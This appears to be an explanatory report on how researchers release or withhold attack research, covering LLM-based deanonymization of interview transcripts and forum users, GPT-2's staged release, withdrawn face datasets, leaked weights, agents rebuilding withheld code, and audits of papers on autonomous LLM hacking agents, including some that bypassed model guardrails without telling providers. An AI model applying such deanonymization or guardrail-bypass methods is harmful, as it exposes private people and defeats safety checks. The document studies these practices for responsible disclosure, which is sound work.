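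Li outlined the method but withheld the detailed prompts, the code, and the techniques for bypassing the model's guardrails. She reasoned that motivated attackers could easily discover the attack themselves, so publication added little risk, while the warning could help others prevent similar leaks. Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) reports that she also declined to name the model. Lermen and colleagues explicitly followed her example when they withheld their agent.

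Unlike them, Li describes notifying the organisation that could act, Anthropic. She wrote within a day of the release, with a few identified cases as evidence, and suggested hiding the dataset at least temporarily and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

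A person can agree to publish a transcript without understanding that a stranger could identify them from it for fifty cents. The script for the general workforce, a separate group from the scientists, promised that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Some scientists criticised colleagues or admitted to doubts about their own skills. Li observes that the interviewer's follow-up questions gradually drew out identifying details. At her prices, running the search on all 125 scientists' transcripts before release would have cost less than $63. Anthropic could then have shown the affected people what their interviews revealed and asked again for their consent to publish.

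Lermen and colleagues later attacked the same transcripts. Their agent proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists, and they judged nine to be correct. This was the only part of their study that identified people whose names the source had withheld. In their ethics statement, they note that an earlier paper had already performed a similar attack. That precedent is a weak defence, because at least three of the nine were people Li had not identified, if the team's judgements are right. USENIX's rule against using precedent as a justification fits this case. The team did not publish the names, but anyone who reads either paper learns that a small public collection contains identifiable people.

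### What outsiders can check

Readers can confirm from the published counts that the agent was right in 90% of its answers, although the correct, wrong and missing answers add up to 337 people instead of 338. Other researchers can also test the general claim by building a similar attack, but this would not confirm the 45.1% figure.

Nobody outside the team can check how well the identifiers were removed. A language model removed them according to written rules, deleting personal web addresses and account names but keeping employers, hobbies and the names of colleagues. If it missed the name of somebody's software project, an ordinary web search might identify that person, and the attack would seem more effective than it is. An independent reviewer would need only a random sample of the stripped profiles to estimate how often this happened.

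Outsiders also can't tell how much the models remembered from training. More reasoning raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%, which Lermen and colleagues reasonably take as evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. But memory can still matter a lot. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Iyyer (2026) gave models a single text, without web access or a list of candidates, and found that their accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing they had seen in training. People who post on a widely copied forum are at risk whether or not the models rely on memory, but people on a platform absent from the training data may be safer than the Hacker News results suggest.

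The team could have released a file with one row for each of the 987 people in the matching test at almost no risk. Each row would give the pipeline's confidence and whether its answer was right, but no names or profile details. Anyone could use the file to recompute recall at every level of precision. A second file for the scaling test would show how many errors separate 45.1% from 33.0%. Readers could not use these files to prove that the results were genuine, but they could find mistakes in the calculation.

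### Whether the restriction still protects anyone

Lermen acknowledges in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post about the study, that publishing the results and approximate methods carries "some risk of accelerating misuse". The paper probably gives a skilled attacker most of what the code would, because it explains which steps to combine and shows that the combination works. A programmer could write the rest. Withholding the agent is more of an obstacle to someone who would run a finished tool but not build one.

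That group needed the tool less by the end of the year. In November 2026, Iyyer reported that Claude Fable 5.2 could name who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. It also found the usernames behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. In both tests the model received one text and a simple prompt. These results mostly concern people who have published a lot, so withholding the code may still protect someone with a few dozen posts. But it would be hard to justify the restriction in 2027 using only the reasoning from February 2026.

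### Synthetic data and confidential review

Synthetic profiles, which other ETH Zurich researchers had already used to study a related attack, could have replaced some of the withheld data. Outsiders could not have used them to test the web agent, because invented people leave no traces on the web. Libnanews' *IA et anonymat* (2026) describes a later Northeastern study that measured re-identification risk on simulated interviews, which is a reasonable way to test protections without exposing participants. Synthetic data would not have made the code safer to release, since the same code would also work on real profiles.

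Confidential review would have been a better choice. Reviewers could have inspected the code and prompts, run the pipeline on synthetic pairs, and examined a sample of stripped profiles in a controlled environment. In its open science statement, the team explains why the public should not have the files, but does not offer reviewers or auditors this kind of access.

Giving defenders access to the pipeline would also have helped settle the main public criticism. flyingpenguin's *AI Security Researchers Getting Better at Crying Wolf About Privacy* objects that the team tested only people who were not defending themselves. The critic argues that a few false locations and inconsistent career details would make the pipeline's confidence ratings useless. This is plausible for future posts, but the critic offers no experiment, and adding false details now would not remove true ones from old posts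 that others have copied. Researchers with access to the pipeline could plant false details in synthetic profiles and measure the effect.

flyingpenguin also attacks the projection from 89,000 candidates to 100 million, at which the fitted line still gives 27% recall at 90% precision. The criticism is fair, because larger pools may contain many more near-identical people and the line assumes that recall keeps falling at the same rate. Lermen and colleagues attach a similar warning to their Reddit projection, and they had already acknowledged the problems of memorised data and unusually open users. They agree with the critic, too, that the main change is in cost and that a skilled human investigator could use the same clues.

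### The follow-up with volunteers

Three members of the team returned to the subject in December 2026 with *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), whose design avoids several of these problems. Volunteers agreed to let an agent investigate them. The agent answered intrusive questions about them as well as professional investigators did, at one-eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers could also judge the findings about themselves, which gave the researchers a better check than their own guesses about the interview transcripts.

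According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers again withheld the agent's implementation because of the risk of misuse. Consent made the experiment fairer to the volunteers, but the agent sometimes uncovered affairs and hidden relatives, and those partners and relatives may never have agreed to take part.

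## After publication: rebuilding, leaks and withdrawal

A team that withholds a file controls it only until somebody rebuilds or leaks it. GPT-2 is still the best-documented example of how long that takes. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 and released it in full nine months later.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of coherent text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of the release, lists the misuses the company feared: fake news, emails impersonating someone, and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes, measured by the number of learned parameters. Larger versions wrote coherently more often, so OpenAI released the smallest first and studied each one before deciding whether to release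 the next.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters of the released model | What else became public |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI's paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI's first report on the release, and a replica by two students |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector |

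Four research organisations studied the model for OpenAI in the meantime. The standard agreement required partners to update OpenAI every four weeks and send it any manuscript 30 days before submission. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors could report unflattering findings without fear of losing access.

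The partners' work did inform the last step. Researchers at Cornell showed people fake news stories picked from the model's best outputs. Readers found about 66% of the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible, and about 75% of those from each of the two largest versions, similar to the rate for real New York Times articles. A follow-up without hand-picked stories also found a smaller gap between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. OpenAI had therefore already released most of the ability it was worried about when it published the 774-million version in August.

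Outsiders had also caught up. Gokaslan and a fellow student published their replica in August, three months before OpenAI released its largest model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated the largest version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. According to Crootof, he wanted to help establish norms for responsible release. OpenAI had little warning. Solaiman and colleagues say they were largely unable to find out how far other groups had got, because researchers usually keep results private until they publish.

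OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate. It found people discussing how to misuse the model, but nobody sharing code or misusing the model on a large scale. Most of the discussion had died down by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI thought press coverage of the launch had attracted them, so its own warning may have caused some of the interest. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring would probably miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

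Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and some suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". Its defenders appreciated the caution, and several other groups soon limited their own releases. OpenAI concluded that the delay had mostly affected attackers with low or moderate skills. None of this shows whether the delay prevented harm. If nobody visibly misused the smaller models, the largest may have been harmless too, or the delay may have kept it from would-be misusers until they lost interest. It is clearer that withholding the model stopped being a barrier to others after about six months.

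### Grover and the argument for releasing a generator

*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, which introduced the fake-news generator Grover, argued that defenders needed access to the model. The largest version of Grover recognised text from Grover models with 92% accuracy, and the paper cited this as a reason to release large generators. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits, but replied that it also enables misuse and that no detector is perfect.

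OpenAI's later experiments weakened the Grover team's argument. A detector built on RoBERTa, which cannot generate text the way GPT-2 does, recognised output from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. It consistently outperformed a detector built on a GPT-2 of similar size. Training the detector required samples of GPT-2's output, but OpenAI had published such samples in May, so others could build one without access to the model. A team that withholds a generator can also publish samples of its output.

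Samples of a model's output help defenders less once attackers modify the model. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews without updating one of its simpler detectors, the detector's accuracy fell to 76%. To prepare for modified versions, defenders need the model itself, which a team can give them privately. OpenAI and the Grover team acted more alike than their arguments suggested. The Grover team gave researchers early access and at first held back a large version, partly because of OpenAI's reasoning.

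### Withdrawn datasets stay in use

Withdrawing a released file rarely takes it out of circulation. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite three datasets of faces and people, including two that their creators had withdrawn. MS-Celeb-1M contained about ten million images that Microsoft researchers had collected from the web. DukeMTMC contained video of people walking around Duke University's campus, for testing software that tracks people across cameras. Both datasets disappeared from their official websites in April 2019, after critics objected that the people in them had not consented and that companies linked to mass surveillance were using the data.

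Peng and colleagues then counted how often papers published in 2020 used each dataset. They read a sample of about a fifth of the papers they had found.

| Uses in the 2020 sample | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Datasets derived from it | 17 | 72 |
| Models trained on it | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 73 |

Scaling that up gives roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in one year. Some of these projects must have started before the withdrawal, so the figures overstate how many researchers ignored it. But the search also missed some papers and derived datasets.

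Nearly all the later uses of DukeMTMC came through copies its creators did not control. One derived dataset, a set of cropped images of individual people, accounted for 63 of the 73 uses. The withdrawal worked in the narrow sense that Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original DukeMTMC anywhere. MS-Celeb-1M, by contrast, was still on file-sharing sites, and 20 code repositories still offered models trained on it.

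The withdrawals were also unclear. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the ethics board's conditions, but the dataset's website simply disappeared. Neither team asked people to stop using the data. When Microsoft took down its website, it also removed the licence, which had forbidden redistribution. The creators of Tiny Images, another withdrawn dataset, did better by asking researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Peng and colleagues did not measure whether researchers complied.

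More recent evidence comes from individual papers, which show that withdrawn datasets are still used but not how common this is. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) notes that people frequently redistribute withdrawn face datasets, and that two leading computer-vision conferences now caution authors against using them. *How Private is Private?* (October 2026) still used a dataset derived from MS-Celeb-1M to test methods for disguising faces. It acknowledges the lack of consent, and its release includes no images or embeddings.

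In November, *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) used another dataset derived from MS-Celeb-1M. It checked how many of the dataset's 93,431 people also appear in WebFace42M, a separate collection, and flagged 82,780 of them (89%). Even if every copy of MS-Celeb-1M disappeared, most of these people's faces would still be in circulation. A team that publishes profiles or embeddings should therefore assume that it can never fully withdraw them.

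### Leaks from restricted access

Restricted files can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Stability AI had intended to publish them anyway, so it mainly lost time for checks between the two stages. A leak does more damage when a team plans never to release the file.

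Leaked weights are hard to remove because people convert them into new formats and upload them again. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found an average of 2.4 repackaged versions for each model it studied, and deleting the original upload does not remove those versions.

A team needs different plans for leaked tools and leaked records. If attack code leaks, attackers have it, so withholding it mostly disadvantages defenders and reviewers. The team should tell the affected companies at once and give them the leaked version. If records of real people leak, every additional copy can still do harm. The team should ask hosts to remove the files, warn the people concerned, and notify the data protection authority where the law requires it. It should not confirm that a circulating file is genuine by posting a link or a sample. To do this quickly, the team needs a list of everyone who received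 the file, with dates and contact details.

### AI agents that rebuild code from a paper

In 2019, rebuilding a withheld method took weeks of skilled work. AI agents are reducing this work, although they still failed on most papers in the 2026 measurements. In *RECLAIM*, the best agent reproduced only five of the 33 papers that came without code. Each attempt could use up to 96 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which would cost $192 at the benchmark's rate, plus the cost of running the agent.

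An attacker could probably do better than five in 33. The benchmark required agents to match a specific published number within a set tolerance, while an attacker only needs a tool that works. Partial results were much more common than full ones. On papers that came with code but no trained model, the strongest agent fully reproduced nine of 33 but got at least partway on 22. Agents had one try at each paper, and failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget before stopping. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part against the paper's figures, and a moderately careful user could tell the agent to make those checks. The benchmark also didn't include any agents from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

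The attacker's task is harder in one respect, because all 33 papers used public datasets, while somebody rebuilding the forum study would first have to collect the accounts and profiles. Researchers who publish attacks may also leave out prompts and settings on purpose.

Other studies from 2026 suggest that having the code still makes a large difference. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave two agents the original data and code for 54 papers and concluded that agents are becoming reliable at running established analyses. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) withheld the code and found that every agent had trouble reproducing whole tables and papers accurately. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, but it covers only four papers, which describe well-known methods with public implementations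 that the agents may have seen in training.

These results will date quickly. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, counted in the time people need for the same task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, and that the update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. Suppose a withheld program would take a skilled person k times as long to rebuild as the longest task that agents can complete today. If horizons keep doubling every four months, the time in months until agents can rebuild it is roughly

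$$t = 4 \times \log_2 k.$$

For a program that takes four times as long, this gives a rough estimate of eight months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found the doubling time fairly stable, but calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would put the estimate anywhere from about three months to just over a year. Rebuilding an attack may also be harder than METR's software tasks, especially when the paper describing it is vague.

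Agents are weaker at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America also reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Even without the code, an agent can learn from a paper on a new attack which approach to try and what counts as success, so it can skip the part that requires the most judgement. The remaining work is often easy to check automatically. For example, someone rebuilding an inversion attack can test it on texts they already have.

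A team running the rebuild test described earlier should therefore allow several attempts, tell the agent to check its work in stages, and judge whether the result would be useful to an attacker. It should also record whether the agent failed or refused. A refusal is weaker protection than a failure, because an attacker can switch to a model that doesn't refuse.

### Which restrictions should expire

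An agent can rebuild a program from a good description, but it can't rebuild a dataset this way because the description doesn't contain the records. Restrictions on programs and datasets should therefore end under different conditions.

| Artefact | Can an outsider rebuild it from the paper? | What to do when the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code and prompts | Increasingly, yes | Release them once withholding no longer stops many attackers |
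| Attack model trained on public data | Yes, with enough computing power | Treat it like code, but allow for the cost of training |
| Attack model trained on private records | Only approximately | Keep it restricted, then destroy it |
| Records of real people, and their embeddings | No, except for records still public elsewhere | Destroy them |
| Matches between accounts and names | Only by repeating the attack on the same people | Destroy them first |

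Withholding code will probably become less of an obstacle to both reviewers and attackers. A reviewer with a capable agent can build an independent version from the paper and check whether the method works. If the agent succeeds, withholding the code has done little harm to science, but it also gives little protection, because attackers can do the same. The team may as well then release the original, so that others can find errors that a new version would not share.

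No such change is coming for the records. An attacker in 2028 may be able to collect the forum's current pages again, but not the posts and profile links that users have deleted since the study. A copy of the dataset would still contain them. The embeddings may become more dangerous as inversion methods improve. Reviewers cannot rebuild the records either, so the team should arrange for an independent check while it still has them.

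### A maintenance procedure

Someone needs to maintain a restriction for longer than a typical research contract lasts. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers plan a benchmark's retirement when they create it and name a contact who stays responsible afterwards. The same advice works for withheld artefacts, and the team can act on it before publishing the paper.

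1. Name an owner and a deputy, with a shared address that will outlast both of their jobs. The owner passes access requests to whoever decides them, keeps the list of recipients, and answers people who want their records removed. At least one of the two should have a permanent post, or the institution's data archive should take over the role.
2. Set a review date for each file. Six months is reasonable for code at the current pace of AI progress. For personal records, set a destruction date as well, and require a written reason to extend it.
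3. Write down what would trigger an earlier decision. For code, release triggers could be a successful rebuild test, a comparable public tool, or a working defence. Triggers for tightening access or withdrawing a file could be a leak, a case of misuse, a removal request, or the discovery that somebody can identify a person in a supposedly safe file.
4. Keep a permanent public page that lists every artefact, its version, its status and the date of the next review. It should stay online after the files have gone. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) observes that creators often withdraw datasets without giving a reason or telling people to stop using them, and suggests that repositories provide versions and a responsible contact.
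5. State in the terms of access whether they cover derived datasets, embeddings and trained models. Peng and colleagues found that only three of 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M kept its ban on commercial use.

When the team withdraws a file, it should post a notice wherever it published the file, write to everyone on the recipient list, and ask the hosts of known copies to display the notice. San Joaquin and colleagues also want the notice to explain how to interpret earlier results. If the forum team discovered that its language model had copied details from real people into some of the synthetic pairs, its notice could read as follows, again with invented facts.

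> We have withdrawn version 1 of the synthetic pairs because 14 of the 5,000 contain career details copied from real people. We ask anyone who has version 1 to stop using it and delete it, along with any embeddings or models made from it. Version 2 replaces the affected pairs. Our matching accuracy on version 2 is still 66%, so comparisons with our published result remain valid. The owner's address is at the top of this page, and we will review the dataset again on 1 December 2027.

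The notice should not say which 14 pairs are affected, because anyone who kept version 1 could then look them up.

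## What audits show about researchers' practice

Most published papers do not report the steps that the previous sections recommend. The evidence comes from audits, in which researchers read many papers and record the same facts about each. Audits cover only what authors wrote, so if a team warned a vendor but left that out of its paper, the auditors count the team as not having warned anyone.

### Recognising a risk and acting on it

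*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) examines 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution is a working language-model agent that breaks into computer systems by itself. Release matters a great deal for these agents because anyone with a copy can point one at a new target. Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers through Scopus, a database of academic publications, and 19 among works that cite two early papers in the field, one of which is their own.

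Happe coded each paper on eleven points drawn from the Menlo Report and conferences' ethics rules. Two language models coded the same papers, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

Of the 54 papers, 31 (57%) acknowledged that people could misuse the agent, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito counted three kinds as concrete: reporting a flaw or guardrail bypass to those who can fix it, restricting access to the agent, and giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. If generic security advice also counts, the share rises to a third. Most papers (91%) described how the researchers protected their own experiment, for example by isolating the agent from other machines, but someone who downloads the agent can remove that protection.

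Only four papers explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision. Two mentioned that better models would make the agent easier to abuse, although an attacker can often upgrade such a tool just by connecting it to a newer model.

Nine papers (17%) described bypassing a model's guardrails, and none mentioned telling the model's provider. Vendors' policies may partly explain this, since more exclude jailbreak reports than accept them. Happe and Cito suggest that researchers have come to see the bypass as a routine step that isn't worth reporting.

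Research on language-model security more broadly has similar gaps. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, sampled 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, for "security" combined with terms such as "backdoor" and "inversion". In each paper, they looked for an ethics section, then checked the places where authors usually reflect on their work, then searched the full text for words related to "ethics".

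In an audit of 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics, and only 37% mentioned misuse. Some papers described their proposed defences as impossible to misuse, while another warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

None of the 80 papers declared coordinated disclosure. This is less worrying in the many cases where researchers attacked models they had trained themselves or older public models such as BERT, which often have no vendor to issue a fix. But papers that attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, didn't mention disclosure either. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting those affected 60 to 90 days before publication. For a small developer's open model, a notice on the site that hosts it may be the best option.

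### Whether missing code is a failure

Lent and colleagues classed 36% of the papers as "functionally closed-source", a category that includes papers with broken links or empty repositories. They count this as a failure because security researchers who disclose a flaw publicly normally supply code that helps others defend against it. In their view, attackers will always find time to rebuild an attack from the paper, while defenders are busy and need code they can run. They cite the security company Rapid7, which reported that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure.

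This argument applies only to attackers who can rebuild the code. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that withholding code mainly stops attackers who can't rebuild it. The Rapid7 figure also supports delay, because if attackers act within a day, releasing working code before a fix exists gives defenders almost no time to use it.

For most papers in this sample, however, Lent and colleagues are probably right. An attack on a model that the researchers trained themselves endangers few people directly, and others need the code to test defences. The case for withholding code is much stronger for something like the forum study, where the code works on real people. Lent and colleagues allow for such cases by recommending that researchers release code "when appropriate" and otherwise explain in the paper why they withheld it. They also tell authors who cannot release their code to ask whether they should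 publish the attack at all.

The audit did not record whether authors gave a reason for missing code. The 36% therefore includes both deliberate restrictions and neglected repositories, which call for different responses.

### Deliberate withholding and silence

Happe and Cito recorded stated reasons for withholding code or restricting access. In their sample, 21 papers (39%) released their agents' code and another six (11%) printed the prompts. Four (7%) withheld the code or restricted access for stated security reasons, and 23 (43%) did not mention availability.

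Happe and Cito compared the 27 papers that released code or prompts with the 27 that released neither. The second group seemed to do less for defenders, since only 26% of its papers reported any countermeasure, even generic advice, compared with 41% of the first group. However, the comparison counts deliberate withholding as a countermeasure, and most papers in the second group never said they were withholding anything.

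According to the published totals, 17 papers gave defenders some advice. Of these, 11 had released code or prompts and six had released neither. Among all the papers that released neither, seven gave advice, stated a restriction, or did both. Six gave advice and four stated a restriction, so three must have done both.

| What the paper did | Papers | Papers that gave defenders advice |
|---|---|---|
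| Released code or prompts | 27 | 11 (41%) |
| Withheld or restricted code for stated security reasons | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| Said nothing about availability | 23 | 3 (13%) |

The lack of advice is thus concentrated in the papers that said nothing. Four papers are too few to show that teams that deliberately withhold code generally help defenders more. It would make sense, though, since a team that restricts its code after thinking carefully about misuse has probably also thought about defence. Some of the 23 may have public code, because Happe and Cito recorded only what the papers mentioned.

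In an older and much larger sample, researchers also usually did not explain why their data were unavailable. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, studied 744 papers that used machine learning, published at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Two people reviewed each paper. In 269 papers, the authors had collected data that outsiders could not obtain, sometimes because of a dead link. The authors gave no reason in 243 of these papers (90%) and said in the rest that the data were sensitive or proprietary.

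Some artefacts disappear by accident. *From Runnable to Verifiable*, an August 2026 audit of 104 papers on using language models to confirm software flaws, reports a publicly reachable main artefact for 59 of them. Two artefacts were online at the first check but expired before the auditors could download them, because they had been shared through a service for anonymous peer review whose links are temporary.

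If authors don't explain why a file is missing, readers can't tell whether it is dangerous, lost or just untidy. The open science appendix that USENIX Security now requires should help future auditors distinguish these cases. Happe and Cito expect less from the new ethics rules, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms without reducing any. They want conferences to ask explicitly about release conditions and advice for defenders.

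Researchers have expressed more support for scrutiny than these papers suggest. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 500 machine-learning researchers, and a strong majority thought institutions should review research for potential harms before publication. The survey dates from 2019 and covered a broader group than the people who build hacking agents, so it does not show that any researcher acted against their own stated views.

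### What artefact evaluation has changed

Withholding code does less harm to science if the code would not have run anyway, and much of the code that researchers release does not run. Olszewski and colleagues found code for 298 of the 744 papers they examined (40%) and tried to run all of it, allowing an hour to fix problems and ten hours to train a model. More than half of the artefacts (56%) did not run. Only 59 papers (8% of the 744) had code that reproduced their results, defined as coming within 5% of the claimed figure. Some of the code failed because of its age, since code that ran in 2015 may depend on libraries that no longer exist.

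Olszewski and colleagues also tested whether artefact evaluation had led more authors to share code. They compared papers from before 2020 with later ones, because USENIX Security introduced its evaluation committee that year. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068), and they concluded that such committees had not yet achieved their goals. The test was too weak to support that conclusion because it pooled all four conferences. The other three had no committee during the period, so their papers would have diluted any effect at USENIX.

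At USENIX, evaluated artefacts seemed to work more often than others, but there were too few to test this properly, and authors whose code already works have more reason to volunteer for evaluation. The comparison also found two papers whose authors had, in 2022, shown sensitive user data only to the committee. Private data could therefore already be checked confidentially several years before USENIX wrote its current rules.

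*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (2025), a follow-up by Olszewski and colleagues, used a better comparison. It examined 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023 at four other security conferences. ACSAC and WiSec had introduced artefact evaluation in 2017, while AsiaCCS and EuroS&P had none and served as controls. The share of papers with artefacts rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023. Of the 579 artefacts, 35% ran.

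Evaluation seems to have helped at ACSAC, where evaluated artefacts were between 7 and 54 percentage points more likely to run than unevaluated ones (95% confidence interval). It had no clear effect at WiSec, where the interval ran from 18 points worse to 27 points better. ACSAC's evaluators spend a month exchanging problems and corrections with authors, whereas WiSec's evaluators try the artefact and report the result. This could plausibly explain the different results, although authors at both conferences chose whether to take part.

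The largest audit so far also found that policy changes did not consistently coincide with increases in sharing. *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to find artefact links in close to 9,000 papers published at the four leading conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily over the period, and policy changes did coincide with a clear move towards more stable hosting. For research on how people use security tools, *How Transparent is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (2025) reports no observed effect of artefact evaluation on how fully authors described their work.

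A badge for reproduced results does not guarantee that an artefact is easy for others to use. Mirkovic, Balenson and Liang examined 97 artefacts with such badges in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (2026). They found significant room for improvement, according to *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, a summary by ISI, the institute of two of the researchers.

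A team that withholds its attack code but publishes a working scoring script can give readers more than many public repositories do.

### Insecure code in released artefacts

Released code can also harm the people who download it in good faith. While running artefacts for their follow-up, Olszewski and colleagues found one that switched off a protection against memory attacks on the user's computer and never switched it back on. The instructions did not mention this. The researchers emailed the artefact's authors twice and got no reply.

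In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) looked for such problems in 1,388 artefacts released at the four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used two tools that search code for known weaknesses without running it, and the tools produced 132,431 warnings. For each of the 50 most widespread types of warning, Rani and Rossow examined five examples, each from a different artefact.

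| Result of the examination | Warnings |
|---|---|
| False alarm | 138 |
| Unsafe practice, with no established way for an attacker to exploit it | 102 |
| Plausible route to an attack if others reuse the code | 10 |
| Total | 250 |

One of the ten plausible risks was in a tool that checks specification files, which research groups often share. To save time, the tool stores its results in a format that can run hidden code when opened, and it opens the stored file before checking the file's source. A stranger who shared an ordinary-looking specification with a doctored results file could therefore take over the recipient's computer.

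These figures do not show what share of all artefacts is dangerous, because Rani and Rossow chose common types of warning and the scanners can miss weaknesses they have no rule for. Still, artefact evaluation mainly checks whether code works, and neither Happe and Cito nor Lent and colleagues included this risk in their coding categories. A stakeholder analysis should cover the people who will run the code, including any reviewers who receive it in confidence.

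Rani and Rossow built SAFE, a system that uses a language model to sort the warnings. With Claude Sonnet 5, it distinguished real weaknesses from false alarms with 94.4% accuracy, but it recognised only four of the ten plausible risks. With GPT-5.6, it recognised nine and wrongly added six others. The second result is more useful for a check before release, because a person can quickly dismiss the six mistakes. Sorting cost at most $0.23 per warning, or about $22 for an artefact with the average number of warnings. Rani and Rossow propose an optional badge for authors who run this kind of check and fix or document the serious problems.

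### Misuse that nobody has traced

None of these audits traces a real attack to a released research artefact or estimates how many attacks withholding has prevented. Happe and Cito point out that any attacker can download the 21 agents whose code is public, but they have no evidence on whether attackers do. The audits also don't record who later obtained access to withheld files, or whether the restrictions ever ended.

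Misuse is hard to trace because attackers don't cite the papers they use. They may rewrite the code, or build their own version from the paper's text and leave nothing to recognise. Even a confirmed case would not show whether release caused the harm, since the attacker might have succeeded without the artefact. OpenAI's monitoring of forums for misuse of GPT-2 addressed this question more directly than any of these audits.

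Researchers could collect some evidence fairly easily. A team that releases attack code could include distinctive but harmless strings of text and ask companies that investigate break-ins to search for them in the tools they recover. A careful attacker would remove the strings, but someone who can only download and run a finished tool might well leave them in.
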